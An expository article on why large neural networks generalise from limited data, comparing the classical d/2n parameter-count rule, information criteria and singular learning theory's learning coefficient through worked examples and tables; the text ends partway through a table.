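# Why large neural networks generalise from limited data: parameter counting, singular learning theory and what they leave unexplained

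## The puzzle and the quantities used to state it

A model generalises when it performs well on data that was not used to fit it. A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training searches for parameter values that bring the formula's outputs close to a set of known examples. In a neural network, the formula is a chain of simple steps. Each step multiplies its inputs by parameters, usually called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a fixed curve. An image classifier may have millions of weights, and the network behind a chatbot may have billions or trillions.

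A rule in classical statistics says that a fitted model's loss on new data exceeds the unavoidable minimum by an amount proportional to d/n, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of training examples. Large networks generalise far better than this rule predicts, often with d much greater than n. Researchers have proposed several theories to explain why. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, keeps the form of the rule but replaces d with a different number. Other theories set upper limits on the error of a trained network, or solve simplified networks exactly. Judging between them requires a few definitions, partly because researchers use one name for two different quantities.

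### Loss, and where the data come from

A loss is a score for one prediction, and lower is better. For a classifier that names what a photograph shows, the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. The photographs might come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Researchers train on 50,000 of them (the training data) and set aside the other 10,000 (the test data).

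*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) states the assumption on which the theory rests, which is that training examples and future examples are all independent draws from one unknown probability distribution. Independent means that one draw doesn't change the odds of the next. A model's expected loss is its average loss over endless further draws. Nobody can compute it without knowing the distribution, but the model's average loss on the test data estimates it. With 10,000 test images and an error rate near 14%, the estimate is typically off by about a third of a percentage point.

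The discussion below covers only new data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A classifier trained on photographs may fail on pencil sketches, and a chatbot may fail on questions unlike anything in its training text, but those failures come from a change of distribution and need a different theory. Sterkenburg and colleagues grant that a single fixed distribution is a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, but the puzzle arises even if we accept it.

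### Log loss, prior and posterior

Many models output probabilities instead of a single answer. The log loss of such a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Take a bent coin that lands heads with probability 0.75. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.5 pays ln 2 = 0.693 nats on every toss, whichever way the coin falls. A model that gives heads the true probability pays 0.288 nats on heads and 1.386 on tails, which averages out at 0.562. No predictor can have a lower average than that, because the remaining loss comes from the randomness of the coin. The difference between the two averages, 0.131 nats, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution q to the model's distribution p:

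K(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln [q(y)/p(y)], summed over the possible outcomes y.

It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Exchanging p and q changes its value, in this case to 0.144, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

A Bayesian model assigns probabilities to the possible settings of its parameters instead of choosing one setting. The prior is the probability of each setting before any data arrive. To get the posterior, one multiplies each setting's prior probability by the probability that setting gives to the data, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the only candidate probabilities of heads for the coin are 0.5 and 0.75, with prior probability one half each, and four tosses come up heads, heads, tails, heads. The first candidate gives that sequence a probability of 0.0625 and the second 0.105, so the posterior is 0.37 for the first and 0.63 for the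 second. To predict the next toss, the model averages the candidates by their posterior weights, which gives 0.657 for heads. The divergence from the truth is now 0.020 nats, compared with 0.131 for a model that always predicts 0.5. More tosses would shrink it further, and the theories are attempts to predict how fast it shrinks as n grows.

The same definitions apply to a neural network, where a single "setting" is a list of perhaps millions of numbers (the weights) and the prior spreads probability over all such lists. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights, repeatedly changes them in small steps that lower the training loss, and ends at one setting instead of computing a posterior. How far Bayesian results apply to networks trained this way is a separate question.

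### Two quantities with one name

The *excess loss* of a model is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor could reach. For log loss, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The *generalisation gap* is the model's expected loss minus its loss on the training data.

The gap can be small while the excess loss is large, and vice versa. A model that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 nats on every toss, in the training data and in new data. Its gap is therefore exactly zero, but its excess loss stays at 0.131 nats however many tosses one collects. For the opposite case, suppose 10% of the labels on a set of cat and dog photographs are swapped at random, in both the training and test data. Even a classifier that identifies every animal correctly will disagree with 10% of these labels. A network that fits every training label, including the swapped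 ones, and disagrees with 11% of new labels has a gap of 11 percentage points but an excess loss of only 1 point. It is nearly as good as a predictor can be, although its training error of zero was no guide to its error on new labels.

Sterkenburg and colleagues state the second case in general terms. If the best possible classifier has an error rate of q, then any classifier that fits its training data perfectly has a gap of at least q, however much data it is trained on. A theory that only limits the gap is therefore of little use for such a classifier, even a very good one.

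Excess loss has two sources. Even the best setting of the parameters may predict less well than the best possible predictor, as with a straight line fitted to curved data, and training on a limited sample may miss that best setting. The ratio d/n concerns only the second source. A bigger network can reduce the first but, by the classical rule, increases the second.

"Generalisation error" can refer to either quantity, so readers have to check which one a paper uses. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, use it for the difference between test and training error, as does *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026). Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, uses it for the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's prediction, which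 is excess log loss. Some textbooks use it for the expected loss. The network with the swapped labels has a generalisation error of 1% or 11%, depending on the author. Confusing the two quantities does little harm on clean image data, where they nearly coincide because the training error and the lowest reachable error are both close to zero. It can reverse a conclusion when the labels are noisy or the data is text.

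### More parameters than examples

Zhang and colleagues trained a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. It had 1,649,402 weights, or 33 for every image. They turned off the usual methods of limiting overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights. The network classified all the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. They also trained a simpler network with 1,735,178 weights, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. It also classified all the training images correctly, but only 52.39% of the test images. Both test results are far above the 10% expected from random guessing. The second network made more than three times as many test errors as the first, even though the two had the same sample size, the same training error and nearly the same number of parameters, so no formula that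 contains only those three numbers can explain the difference.

Most functions that fit the training data would fail on new data, yet training finds one that does not. Zhang and colleagues proved that a certain two-layer network can reproduce any labels on n inputs if it has 2n weights plus one for each number in an input. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so about 123,000 weights are enough to match any labelling of all 60,000 images, training and test together. With the 50,000 training labels fixed at their correct values, there are still 10^10,000 ways to label the test images, and some setting of the weights produces each one. On average, these labellings are wrong on about 90% of the test images, and fewer than one in 10^2,000 gets even half of them right. The standard networks are flexible in the same way, since they too can fit randomly assigned labels.

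This contradicts no theorem, but it still lacks an explanation. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the classical results guarantee good generalisation for models of limited flexibility and do not rule it out for other models.

One possible reply is that we should not count functions, because training moves through settings of the weights, and many settings can produce the same function. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that settings that fit the data and generalise take up vastly more volume than those that fit the data but do not generalise. That may well be right, and it would explain why training tends to find functions that generalise. It would not explain why the volume is divided that way, which depends on how the network turns weights into functions.

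A large number of parameters does not by itself produce such a division, as a polynomial shows. If a polynomial of degree 500,000 is fitted to 50,000 data points, the points leave about 450,000 of its coefficients undetermined, and one would expect the curve to pass through every point and swing wildly in between. A network with 500,000 weights trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits has the same ratio of parameters to data, yet it classifies new digits well. Adding weights usually improves the network further, whereas adding higher powers is likely to make the polynomial worse.

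However, this comparison assumes that nothing guides the choice among the polynomials that fit the data. Wilson fits a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on each coefficient that grows steeply with the power of its term. The fitted curve is simple where the data are simple, but it can also pass through data that are pure noise. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes a similar effect with Legendre polynomials, a standard family with one member for each degree. As more of these polynomials are added to the fit, the test error falls, rises, and then falls again once there are more coefficients than data points, provided the exact fit with the smallest coefficients is used.

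So a polynomial can behave rather like a network when something favours simple curves among the exact fits. Wilson concludes that the behaviour of networks is no special mystery, which convincingly answers anyone who thinks that d > n must lead to failure. But the polynomial's bias towards simple curves has an explicit source, either a penalty that the analyst wrote down or the scaling of the chosen family. Nobody wrote down such a bias for networks, and Wilson counts it as an open question why larger networks seem biased towards more compressible solutions.

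### More examples than parameters

Large language models usually have fewer weights than training examples, but discussions of the puzzle often conflate them with networks that have more weights than examples. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a long stream of text, and each token serves as a training example. The Allen Institute for AI documents a training run with more tokens than weights in *Olmo 3* (2025), and the Chinese company DeepSeek documents larger ones in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

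| Network | Parameters | Training examples | Examples per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception on CIFAR-10 | 1.65 million | 50,000 images | 0.03 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion tokens | about 170 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion tokens | about 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 45 trillion tokens | about 60 |

Both columns of counts need qualifying. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its parameters for any one token, and counting only those, it had more than 670 tokens per parameter. The tokens are not independent draws, since each word in a document depends on the words before it, so a theory for independent examples needs some adjustment before it applies to text.

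Models train on most of these tokens only once. The main training run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 stopped just short of one pass through a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, although the mix contains some high-quality text more than once. Repetition is becoming more common because models are outgrowing the supply of human text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured its effect on models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token on its second pass was worth nearly as much as a fresh one, with a ratio of 0.87 to 1.02. The average worth of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh tokens after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300.

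When a model trains on its data in a single pass, the generalisation gap almost disappears, because the loss on each batch, measured just before the weights are updated on it, is a loss on new text. The model has little opportunity to fit its training data perfectly and fail elsewhere, so the argument about the many bad functions is much weaker. The excess loss remains, but nobody can measure it directly because nobody knows the lowest loss that any predictor of human text could reach. Researchers instead infer that minimum from how the loss levels off as models and data grow.

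The classical rule predicts that the part of the excess loss that comes from limited data grows in proportion to d and falls in proportion to 1/n, so ten times as much text should cut it to a tenth. Measured losses follow a different curve. Chai and Xiong, like others before them, fit a constant plus one term that falls with the parameter count and another that falls with the token count, but much more slowly than 1/n. The data term does not include the parameter count, and extra text keeps reducing the loss for longer than the rule implies.

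## Parameter count divided by sample size: the classical estimate

The classical rule estimates the part of the excess loss that comes from fitting a limited sample. For log loss, a model with d parameters fitted to n examples has an expected excess loss of about d/(2n) nats. The bent coin is the simplest case. Its model has one parameter, the probability of heads, and the best fit to a set of tosses is the fraction that came up heads. After 100 tosses, that fraction typically misses the true probability of 0.75 by about 0.04, and the average excess loss under the rule is 1/200 = 0.005 nats per toss. The argument behind this number works for any regular model, meaning one in which different parameter settings give different predictions and the loss is curved in every direction at its minimum.

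### From curvature to d/2n

Let w be the list of d parameters, L(w) the expected loss and Lₙ(w) the average loss on the training data. Let w* minimise L and ŵ minimise Lₙ. For log loss, ŵ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the setting that gives the training data the highest probability. Assume for now that the model contains the true distribution, so that L(w*) is the lowest expected loss any predictor can reach.

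Close to its minimum, a smooth function looks like a bowl. Expanding L around w* to second order gives

L(ŵ) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (ŵ − w*)ᵀ H (ŵ − w*),

where H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives of L at w*, which describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. The first-order term is missing because the slope at a minimum is zero. What remains is to find out how far ŵ lands from w*.

At w*, the slope of the training loss is an average of n independent terms, one per example. Each term has mean zero, but in a finite sample the terms don't cancel exactly. If C is the covariance matrix of a single term, the central limit theorem makes their average approximately normal with covariance C/n. The estimate ŵ sits where the slope of the training loss vanishes. The slope changes at the rate H as w moves, so ŵ − w* is about −H⁻¹ times the leftover slope. It follows that ŵ is approximately normal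 around w*, with covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n. Putting this into the expansion gives an expected excess loss of

tr(CH⁻¹)/2n,

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

If the model is right and the loss is log loss, C and H are the same matrix, the Fisher information. (The second derivative of −ln p is the squared slope of ln p minus p″/p, and the last term averages to zero because the probabilities add up to one at every setting of the parameters.) CH⁻¹ is then the identity matrix, its trace is d, and the excess loss is d/2n.

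In a direction with curvature h, sampling noise gives the training loss a slope with variance h/n at the true parameter value. The squared estimation error therefore averages 1/(hn), which raises the expected loss by ½h × 1/(hn) = 1/(2n), so the curvature cancels. The data determine the parameter less precisely in a shallow direction than in a steep one, but a given squared error raises the loss proportionally less there. This is why we can apply the rule knowing only the number of parameters, not what they do. For the coin, h is 1/(0.75 × 0.25) = 5.33 and the squared error after 100 tosses averages 0.001875, so the expected increase in loss is half their product, or 0.005.

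Amari and Murata (1993), in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, call the result a universal law because it holds for any regular model, whatever its structure. It is still an approximation that applies when n is large. If all 100 tosses came up heads, the fitted model would give tails zero probability, and its expected loss would be infinite. The derivation leaves out such samples, which occur about three times in ten trillion.

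### The training loss and Akaike's criterion

The same expansion, made around the minimum of the training loss, gives

Lₙ(w*) ≈ Lₙ(ŵ) + ½ (ŵ − w*)ᵀ H (ŵ − w*).

The quadratic term is the same as before and averages d/2n. Since w* does not depend on the sample, Lₙ(w*) averages L(w*). On average, the fitted model's training loss is therefore d/2n below L(w*) and its expected loss is d/2n above it, so the generalisation gap is d/n. Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari prove both results in *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks*, as a pair of theorems whose 1/n terms differ only in sign. For example, a coin model fitted to 100 tosses has an average loss of 0.557 nats on those tosses and 0.567 on new ones, where the optimum is 0.562.

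Hirotugu Akaike's information criterion uses this gap as a correction. Adding d/n to the training loss gives an estimate of the expected loss, and multiplying everything by 2n gives the usual form:

AIC = −2 ln(maximum likelihood) + 2d.

One fits several models and keeps the one with the lowest sum of training loss and correction. Adding a useless parameter lowers the training loss by 1/(2n) on average but raises the correction by 1/n, so the sum rises by 1/(2n) on average. This matches the average increase in loss on new data.

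The correction is right on average over many training sets, but in practice there is only one. Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari (1994), in *Network Information Criterion*, point out that the training loss fluctuates from sample to sample by an amount of order 1/√n, which for large n is much larger than a correction of order 1/n. With 100 coin tosses the fluctuation is about 0.048 nats, nearly five times the correction. When one model contains the other, as a network contains the same network with fewer hidden units, the fluctuation is common to both and cancels in the comparison. It doesn't cancel between unrelated models, and they thought many users of Akaike's criterion did not know about this restriction.

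### The Bayesian information criterion

A Bayesian compares models by the probability each gives to the whole training set, averaged over the prior φ(w):

Z = ∫ φ(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w)) dw.

Minus the logarithm of Z is the free energy, and lower is better. For a regular model and large n, nearly all of the integral comes from a small region around ŵ, where the bowl approximation turns the integrand into a bell curve. A direction with curvature h contributes a factor of √(2π/nh), the area under a bell curve of width 1/√(nh). Multiplying d such factors produces n to the power −d/2, and taking logarithms gives

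−ln Z ≈ n Lₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) ln n + terms that do not grow with n.

The prior and the curvatures affect only the last group of terms. The first two terms make up the Bayesian information criterion, which Schwarz introduced in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (1978) and proved for a standard family of distributions. MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), describes the penalty in terms of volume. The model's prior covers a range of parameter settings, only a small share of them remain plausible given the data, and the penalty is minus the log of that share. Each parameter's plausible range shrinks like 1/√n, so each parameter adds ½ ln n to the penalty.

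On the scale of total log loss, Akaike's criterion adds a penalty of 1 nat per parameter. Schwarz's adds ½ ln n, which is larger once there are at least eight examples and is about 3.5 nats at n = 1,000. The two criteria serve different purposes. MIT's course notes *The Bayes Information Criterion (BIC)* (2015) consider a choice between a true model and a larger one that contains it. As n grows, the probability that Schwarz's criterion picks the larger model goes to zero. With Akaike's, that probability approaches a fixed value, about 16% if the larger model has one extra parameter. The notes add that if none of the candidates is true, it is unclear which criterion is better.

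The penalty (d/2) ln n also agrees with the earlier d/2n. The free energy is the total log loss from predicting each example from those before it, so the excess loss on the next example is the growth in the penalty from n to n + 1, which is very nearly d/2n.

### When the model is wrong

Setting C equal to H required a true model. Without one, w* is only the best available setting, and tr(CH⁻¹) can't be simplified to the parameter count. The fitted model's expected loss then exceeds L(w*) by tr(CH⁻¹)/2n, and the gap is tr(CH⁻¹)/n. Kei Takeuchi published this correction to Akaike's criterion in 1976.

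Suppose the model assumes that measurements scatter around an unknown mean with variance 1, while the real variance is 4. The curvature H is 1, since it depends only on the model, but the slopes depend on the data and have variance 4. The trace is therefore 4, so this one parameter raises the expected loss as much as four parameters would if the model had the correct variance. If the real variance were 1/4, the trace would be 1/4 and the increase would be a quarter of that from one parameter in a correct model.

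The network information criterion extends the correction to losses other than log loss and to training with a penalty on the weights. It adds tr(CH⁻¹)/n to the training loss, with C and H computed from the training data, and reduces to Akaike's criterion when the model is true. Murata and colleagues intended it for choosing the number of hidden units in a neural network.

### Effective degrees of freedom

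A penalty on large weights, called a regulariser, also changes the count. Let the penalty be α/2 times the sum of the squared weights, added to the total loss over all n examples. Let s be the curvature of that total loss, before the penalty, along one of the directions in which the bowl is aligned. (These curvatures are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives.) Along such a direction the sum to minimise is ½s(w − ŵ)² + ½αw², and the minimum lies at

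w = ŵ × s/(s + α).

If s is much larger than α, the fit stays where the data put it. If s is much smaller, the penalty holds the weight near zero whatever the data are. MacKay adds up these fractions to get the number of well-measured parameters, or effective degrees of freedom:

γ = Σ s/(s + α).

Here is the sum for a model with five parameters and α = 1, first for one data set and then for ten times as much data of the same kind. The larger data set multiplies every curvature by ten.

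| Curvature s | s/(s + 1) | With ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.500 |
| Total γ | 3.49 | 4.40 |

The five parameters count as 3.5, and more data brings the count closer to five. A stronger penalty lowers the count, for example to 1.5 when α = 100 on the original data.

For linear regression with noise variance σ², γ replaces d in the generalisation gap. The notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) gives a short derivation, assuming that the new data have the same inputs as the training data but fresh noise. The gap in squared error is then twice the average covariance between the noise in each training label and the fitted value at that point, so it measures how much the model has fitted the noise. For a linear fit this equals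 2σ²γ/n, or γ/n in nats. The excess loss is more complicated because it also includes the error from shrinking the weights towards zero.

A model that reproduces all its training labels also reproduces their noise, so by this measure every exact fit has the same expected squared error, 2σ² on fresh labels at the same inputs. This error does not depend on how smooth the curve is between those inputs, so telling a good exact fit from a bad one requires testing on new inputs.

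In *The Effective Number of Parameters*, Moody tested whether the sum also holds for nonlinear models by fitting a three-unit network to 50 noisy points from a function of the same form. Moody's full formula, which accounts for the network's nonlinearity, matched the measured gap between training and test error. The simple sum over curvatures matched the gap only under a very heavy penalty, because it treats the network as linear in its weights, an approximation that was too crude even for three units.

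### Ten coefficients and eleven million weights

For a linear regression with d = 10 coefficients, n = 1,000 examples and normal noise of known variance σ², the rule predicts an excess loss of 10/2,000 = 0.005 nats and a gap of 0.01 nats between training and test loss. The fitted model's squared error should average 0.99σ² on its training data and 1.01σ² on new data.

Linear regression is simple enough to check exactly. The expected training error is 0.99σ². The expected error on new data depends on where the new inputs lie, a distinction that *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (Luo and Zhu, 2025) treats at length. At the training inputs, it is exactly 1.01σ². At fresh inputs drawn from a normal distribution, the excess over σ² is σ²d/(n − d − 1), which brings the expected error to 1.0101σ², so the rule is off by about one part in ten thousand.

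With 900 coefficients and the same 1,000 examples, the rule gives an excess of 0.9σ², but the exact value is 9.1σ², and the excess rises to a peak as d approaches n. So the estimate fails near d = n even for a linear model that meets every other condition.

Now take an image classifier with 11 million weights, a common size, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. The rule gives

11,000,000 / (2 × 50,000) = 110 nats.

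Guessing among ten classes with equal probabilities gives a loss of ln 10 = 2.3 nats. A classifier with an average loss of 110 nats would give the correct class a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁸ on a typical image, whereas real networks of this size classify most new images correctly. The classical estimate also implies that the training loss should lie 110 nats below the optimum. That would make it negative, which is impossible for the log loss of a class probability.

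Replacing d with an effective count would help only if that count were much smaller than d. It would have to fall to 230,000, about 2% of the weights, just to bring the estimate down to the level of guessing, and to 10,000 to bring it down to an excess loss of 0.1 nats.

The estimate looks more plausible for large language models. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, d/2n is only 0.003 nats per token, but this value is meaningful only if the same conditions hold.

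### The assumptions that networks break

*Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation* (Amari, Murata and colleagues, 1997) states the conditions for a neural network. Some setting of the weights must reproduce the true distribution, and the Fisher information at that setting must have an inverse. The parameters must be identifiable, meaning that different settings give different predictions. The examples must be independent, and n must be large compared with d.

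Real data probably never come from a network of exactly the chosen design, but Takeuchi's correction accounts for this. Assuming that examples are independent is reasonable for photographs but doubtful for text. Only the failures of the other three conditions matter.

Identifiability fails in every network with a hidden layer, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the function unchanged. This alone does little harm, because the swapped settings are separate points, each with its own bowl, and the derivation works around any one of them. MacKay multiplies Z by the number of equivalent settings, which adds a constant to log Z.

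The classical derivation fails when a continuous family of parameter settings gives the same function. Take a hidden unit that computes tanh(ax) and passes it on with weight b. If the best value of b is zero, every value of a gives the same function. The loss is then flat along a, so the curvature h is zero and 1/(hn), the formula for the squared error in the fitted a, is infinite. There is no single w* around which the fitted parameters could be normally distributed, and H has no inverse. Murata and colleagues acknowledged that this happens when an outgoing weight is zero or two hidden units coincide. They expected that a limiting value of the trace would still work, but did not prove it. Flatness also does not guarantee a smaller error, since in some linear networks with more hidden units than the true function needs, the maximum-likelihood fit has a larger excess loss than a regular model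 would.

A network may be singular at only some settings of its weights. If the true function needs every hidden unit, the Fisher information at w* can be invertible, and the classical estimate then holds once n is large enough. Amari and colleagues generated their data from such a network, and the theory fitted well in simulations with many examples per parameter. A large network trained on photographs is unlikely to meet this condition, since nothing suggests that the task needs all of its units.

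The third failure is that the sample is too small to constrain all the weights. An image with ten possible labels places at most nine independent constraints on small changes to the weights, because the ten probabilities must add up to one. So 50,000 images constrain at most 450,000 of the 11 million directions. The training loss may also have no minimum. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, scaling up its last layer keeps making it more confident and lowering the log loss, so no maximum-likelihood estimate exists.

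Researchers have still tried to apply Takeuchi's correction to networks. *On the interplay between noise and curvature* (2019) notes that most eigenvalues of H in deep networks are close to zero, and inverts H only in directions where the curvature exceeds a set fraction of the largest curvature. The result depends partly on the fraction chosen.

Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, ran a much larger test, on more than 5,000 networks of 12 designs and four data sets. They approximated the matrices, because the exact ones would need nearly 200 terabytes of memory even for a small eight-layer image network. The estimates correlated well with the generalisation gap in networks close to the kernel regime, where a very wide network's internal features barely change during training and it behaves like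 a linear model. Outside that regime the correlation disappeared. This fits their theoretical argument, which restores the classical conditions only for networks close to the kernel regime. But the correlation shows only that the criterion ranks those networks in roughly the right order, not that it predicts the size of the gap.

The 110 nats therefore do not refute the classical result, which is a theorem about regular models with large samples. Only a model that met those conditions and still missed d/2n on average would contradict it, and the ten-coefficient regression shows how the estimate performs when the conditions hold. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, make the same point about a related classical theory, which measures a model by how compactly it can encode data. That theory also assumes identifiable parameters and an invertible Fisher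 information, and they conclude that it does not apply to neural networks.

The classical result gives no prediction for singular models. Any replacement has to avoid inverting H, as singular learning theory does when it uses the learning coefficient instead of d/2.

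## How singular learning theory replaces the parameter count

Singular learning theory measures how much of the parameter space fits nearly as well as the best setting. For a regular model with d parameters, this measure is d/2. For a neural network it is usually smaller, because many settings of the weights compute the same function.

### Flat directions in a network

The smallest example is a network with weights a and b that outputs abx for input x. Suppose the true output is noise with mean zero. Up to a constant factor, the excess loss is then (ab)², which is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0. The best settings therefore form two lines that cross at the origin. Moving from the origin along either line leaves the network's function unchanged, but moving diagonally changes it. All the second derivatives of (ab)² are zero at the origin, so no quadratic bowl approximates the loss there.

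The earlier hidden unit, b tanh(ax), behaves the same way when its best outgoing weight is zero. For small a, tanh(ax) is close to ax, so the loss near the origin is again close to a multiple of (ab)².

A tanh network is singular only at settings where some units are redundant. But networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, are singular almost everywhere, because doubling a ReLU's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, use this rescaling to prove that the Fisher information has no inverse at any setting where at least one hidden unit has a nonzero incoming weight or bias. Rescaling is only one source of flatness, and their experiments on small networks indicate that the others matter more.

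### Measuring volume instead of counting weights

Let K(w) = L(w) − L(w*) be the excess loss of a setting w over the best setting w*. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all settings with K(w) at most ε. As the tolerance ε shrinks, so does V(ε), and two numbers describe how fast:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold. The whole number m, which is at least 1, is its multiplicity. If m = 1, dividing the tolerance by 100 divides the volume by 100^λ. A larger m makes the volume shrink slightly more slowly.

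In a regular model, the settings with K(w) ≤ ε fill a d-dimensional ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. If the loss is a sum of only d′ squares and is flat in the remaining directions, λ = d′/2. We can therefore read 2λ as the number of parameters that affect the predictions, although it need not be a whole number.

Curvature affects only the constant c. Halving the curvature in one direction multiplies the volume by √2 at every tolerance, whereas making that direction completely flat changes the exponent. Murfet and colleagues therefore object to explaining generalisation by the flatness of a minimum, as measured by the eigenvalues of H. Comparing eigenvalues captures differences in c but misses the difference in λ, which matters more when ε is small.

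An equivalent definition uses the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior. The integral is finite when z is positive. As z falls below zero, the integrand grows without limit near the best settings, and at z = −λ the integral becomes infinite. Close to that point, ζ(z) behaves like a constant times 1/(z + λ)^m, which mathematicians call a pole of order m. The two definitions agree because a volume proportional to ε^λ puts a prior probability proportional to t^(λ−1) dt on losses between t and t + dt, and the integral of t^z t^(λ−1) from 0 to 1 is 1/(z + λ). Each extra factor of ln 1/ε in the volume raises the order of the pole by one.

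### Three losses worked by hand

Take two weights, a and b, each with a uniform prior between −1 and 1.

For the loss a² + b², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε and the whole square has area 4, so V(ε) = πε/4. This gives λ = 1 and m = 1, as expected for a regular model with d = 2. In polar coordinates, the zeta function is proportional to the integral of r^(2z) × r, which is proportional to 1/(2z + 2), so its pole is at z = −1.

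For the loss (ab)², write s for √ε. By symmetry it is enough to consider positive weights, for which the condition is ab ≤ s. If a is below s, every b qualifies, which contributes s to the volume. If a is larger, b must be below s/a, and integrating s/a from s to 1 adds s ln(1/s). Therefore

V(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ ln 1/ε),

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm appears because the strip of good settings along each axis widens towards the crossing. The zeta function is 1/(2z + 1)², with a double pole at −1/2.

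For the loss a²b⁴, the condition is ab² ≤ s. If b is below √s, every a qualifies, which contributes √s. If b is larger, a must be below s/b², which adds √s − s. The total is

V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4) − √ε,

so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. The zeta function is 1/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)), and the pole closest to zero, at −1/4, comes from b.

| Excess loss | λ | m | V(0.0001) | V(0.000001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 1 | 1 | 0.000079 | 0.00000079 |
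| (ab)² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.056 | 0.0079 |
| a²b⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.062 |

About one in 13,000 random settings of a and b comes within 0.0001 nats of the best loss when the loss is a² + b², compared with about one in five when the loss is a²b⁴.

The loss a²b⁴ arises when the true function is zero and the network multiplies its input by b, squares the result and multiplies that by a. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) treats the general case, in which the network raises to the power r instead of squaring. The learning coefficient λ is then 1/(2r) if the true function is zero and 1/2 if it is any other function the network can compute. So λ depends on the true function even though the network always has two weights, whereas in a regular model λ is d/2 for any true function.

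λ also depends on the prior. If the prior is positive at the best settings, λ is at most d/2. But if the prior for the loss (ab)² is proportional to |ab|, it is zero on the whole cross. The zeta function is then proportional to 1/(2z + 2)², and λ rises from 1/2 to 1, the regular value. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice based on the determinant of the Fisher information, is also zero at singular settings. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, points out that λ is at least d/2 with that prior.

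When a loss is a sum of terms that share no weights, its learning coefficient λ is the sum of the terms' learning coefficients. Ten separate copies of the (ab)² loss have 20 weights and λ = 5, the same λ as a regular model with 10 weights. Working out λ for a real architecture is much harder, because its weights do not separate in this way.

### The free energy and the λ/n law

Watanabe proved two results that replace the classical ones. The free energy is

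−ln Z = n Lₙ(w*) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a term that does not grow with n,

and the expected excess loss of the Bayesian prediction, averaged over the posterior, is

λ/n + terms that shrink faster than 1/n.

Here and below, the true distribution is one that the model can represent, unless stated otherwise.

The volume law explains the free energy. The likelihood of a setting falls like exp(−nK(w)), so settings with an excess loss well above 1/n contribute almost nothing to Z. Z is therefore roughly the likelihood at the best setting times V(1/n), the prior probability of settings with an excess loss below 1/n. By the volume law, −ln V(1/n) is λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n plus a constant.

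Urdshals and colleagues derive the same penalty as the length of a message. To compress n examples using a model, the sender must first tell the receiver which of the model's distributions to use. An error of about 1/n in that distribution adds only about one nat to the message for the whole data set, so the sender gains little by specifying it more precisely. A distribution that many parameter settings can produce has a short description, whose length is again minus the log of V(1/n).

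As in the regular case, the excess loss on the next example is the amount by which the penalty grows from n to n + 1. The term λ ln n grows by about λ/n, while ln ln n grows by only about 1/(n ln n). This argument is incomplete because the leftover term could also change between n and n + 1. Watanabe derives the λ/n law separately.

| Excess loss | Penalty at n = 1,000 (nats) | λ/n at n = 1,000 (nats) |
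|---|---|---|
| a² + b² (regular) | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| (ab)² | 1.5 | 0.0005 |
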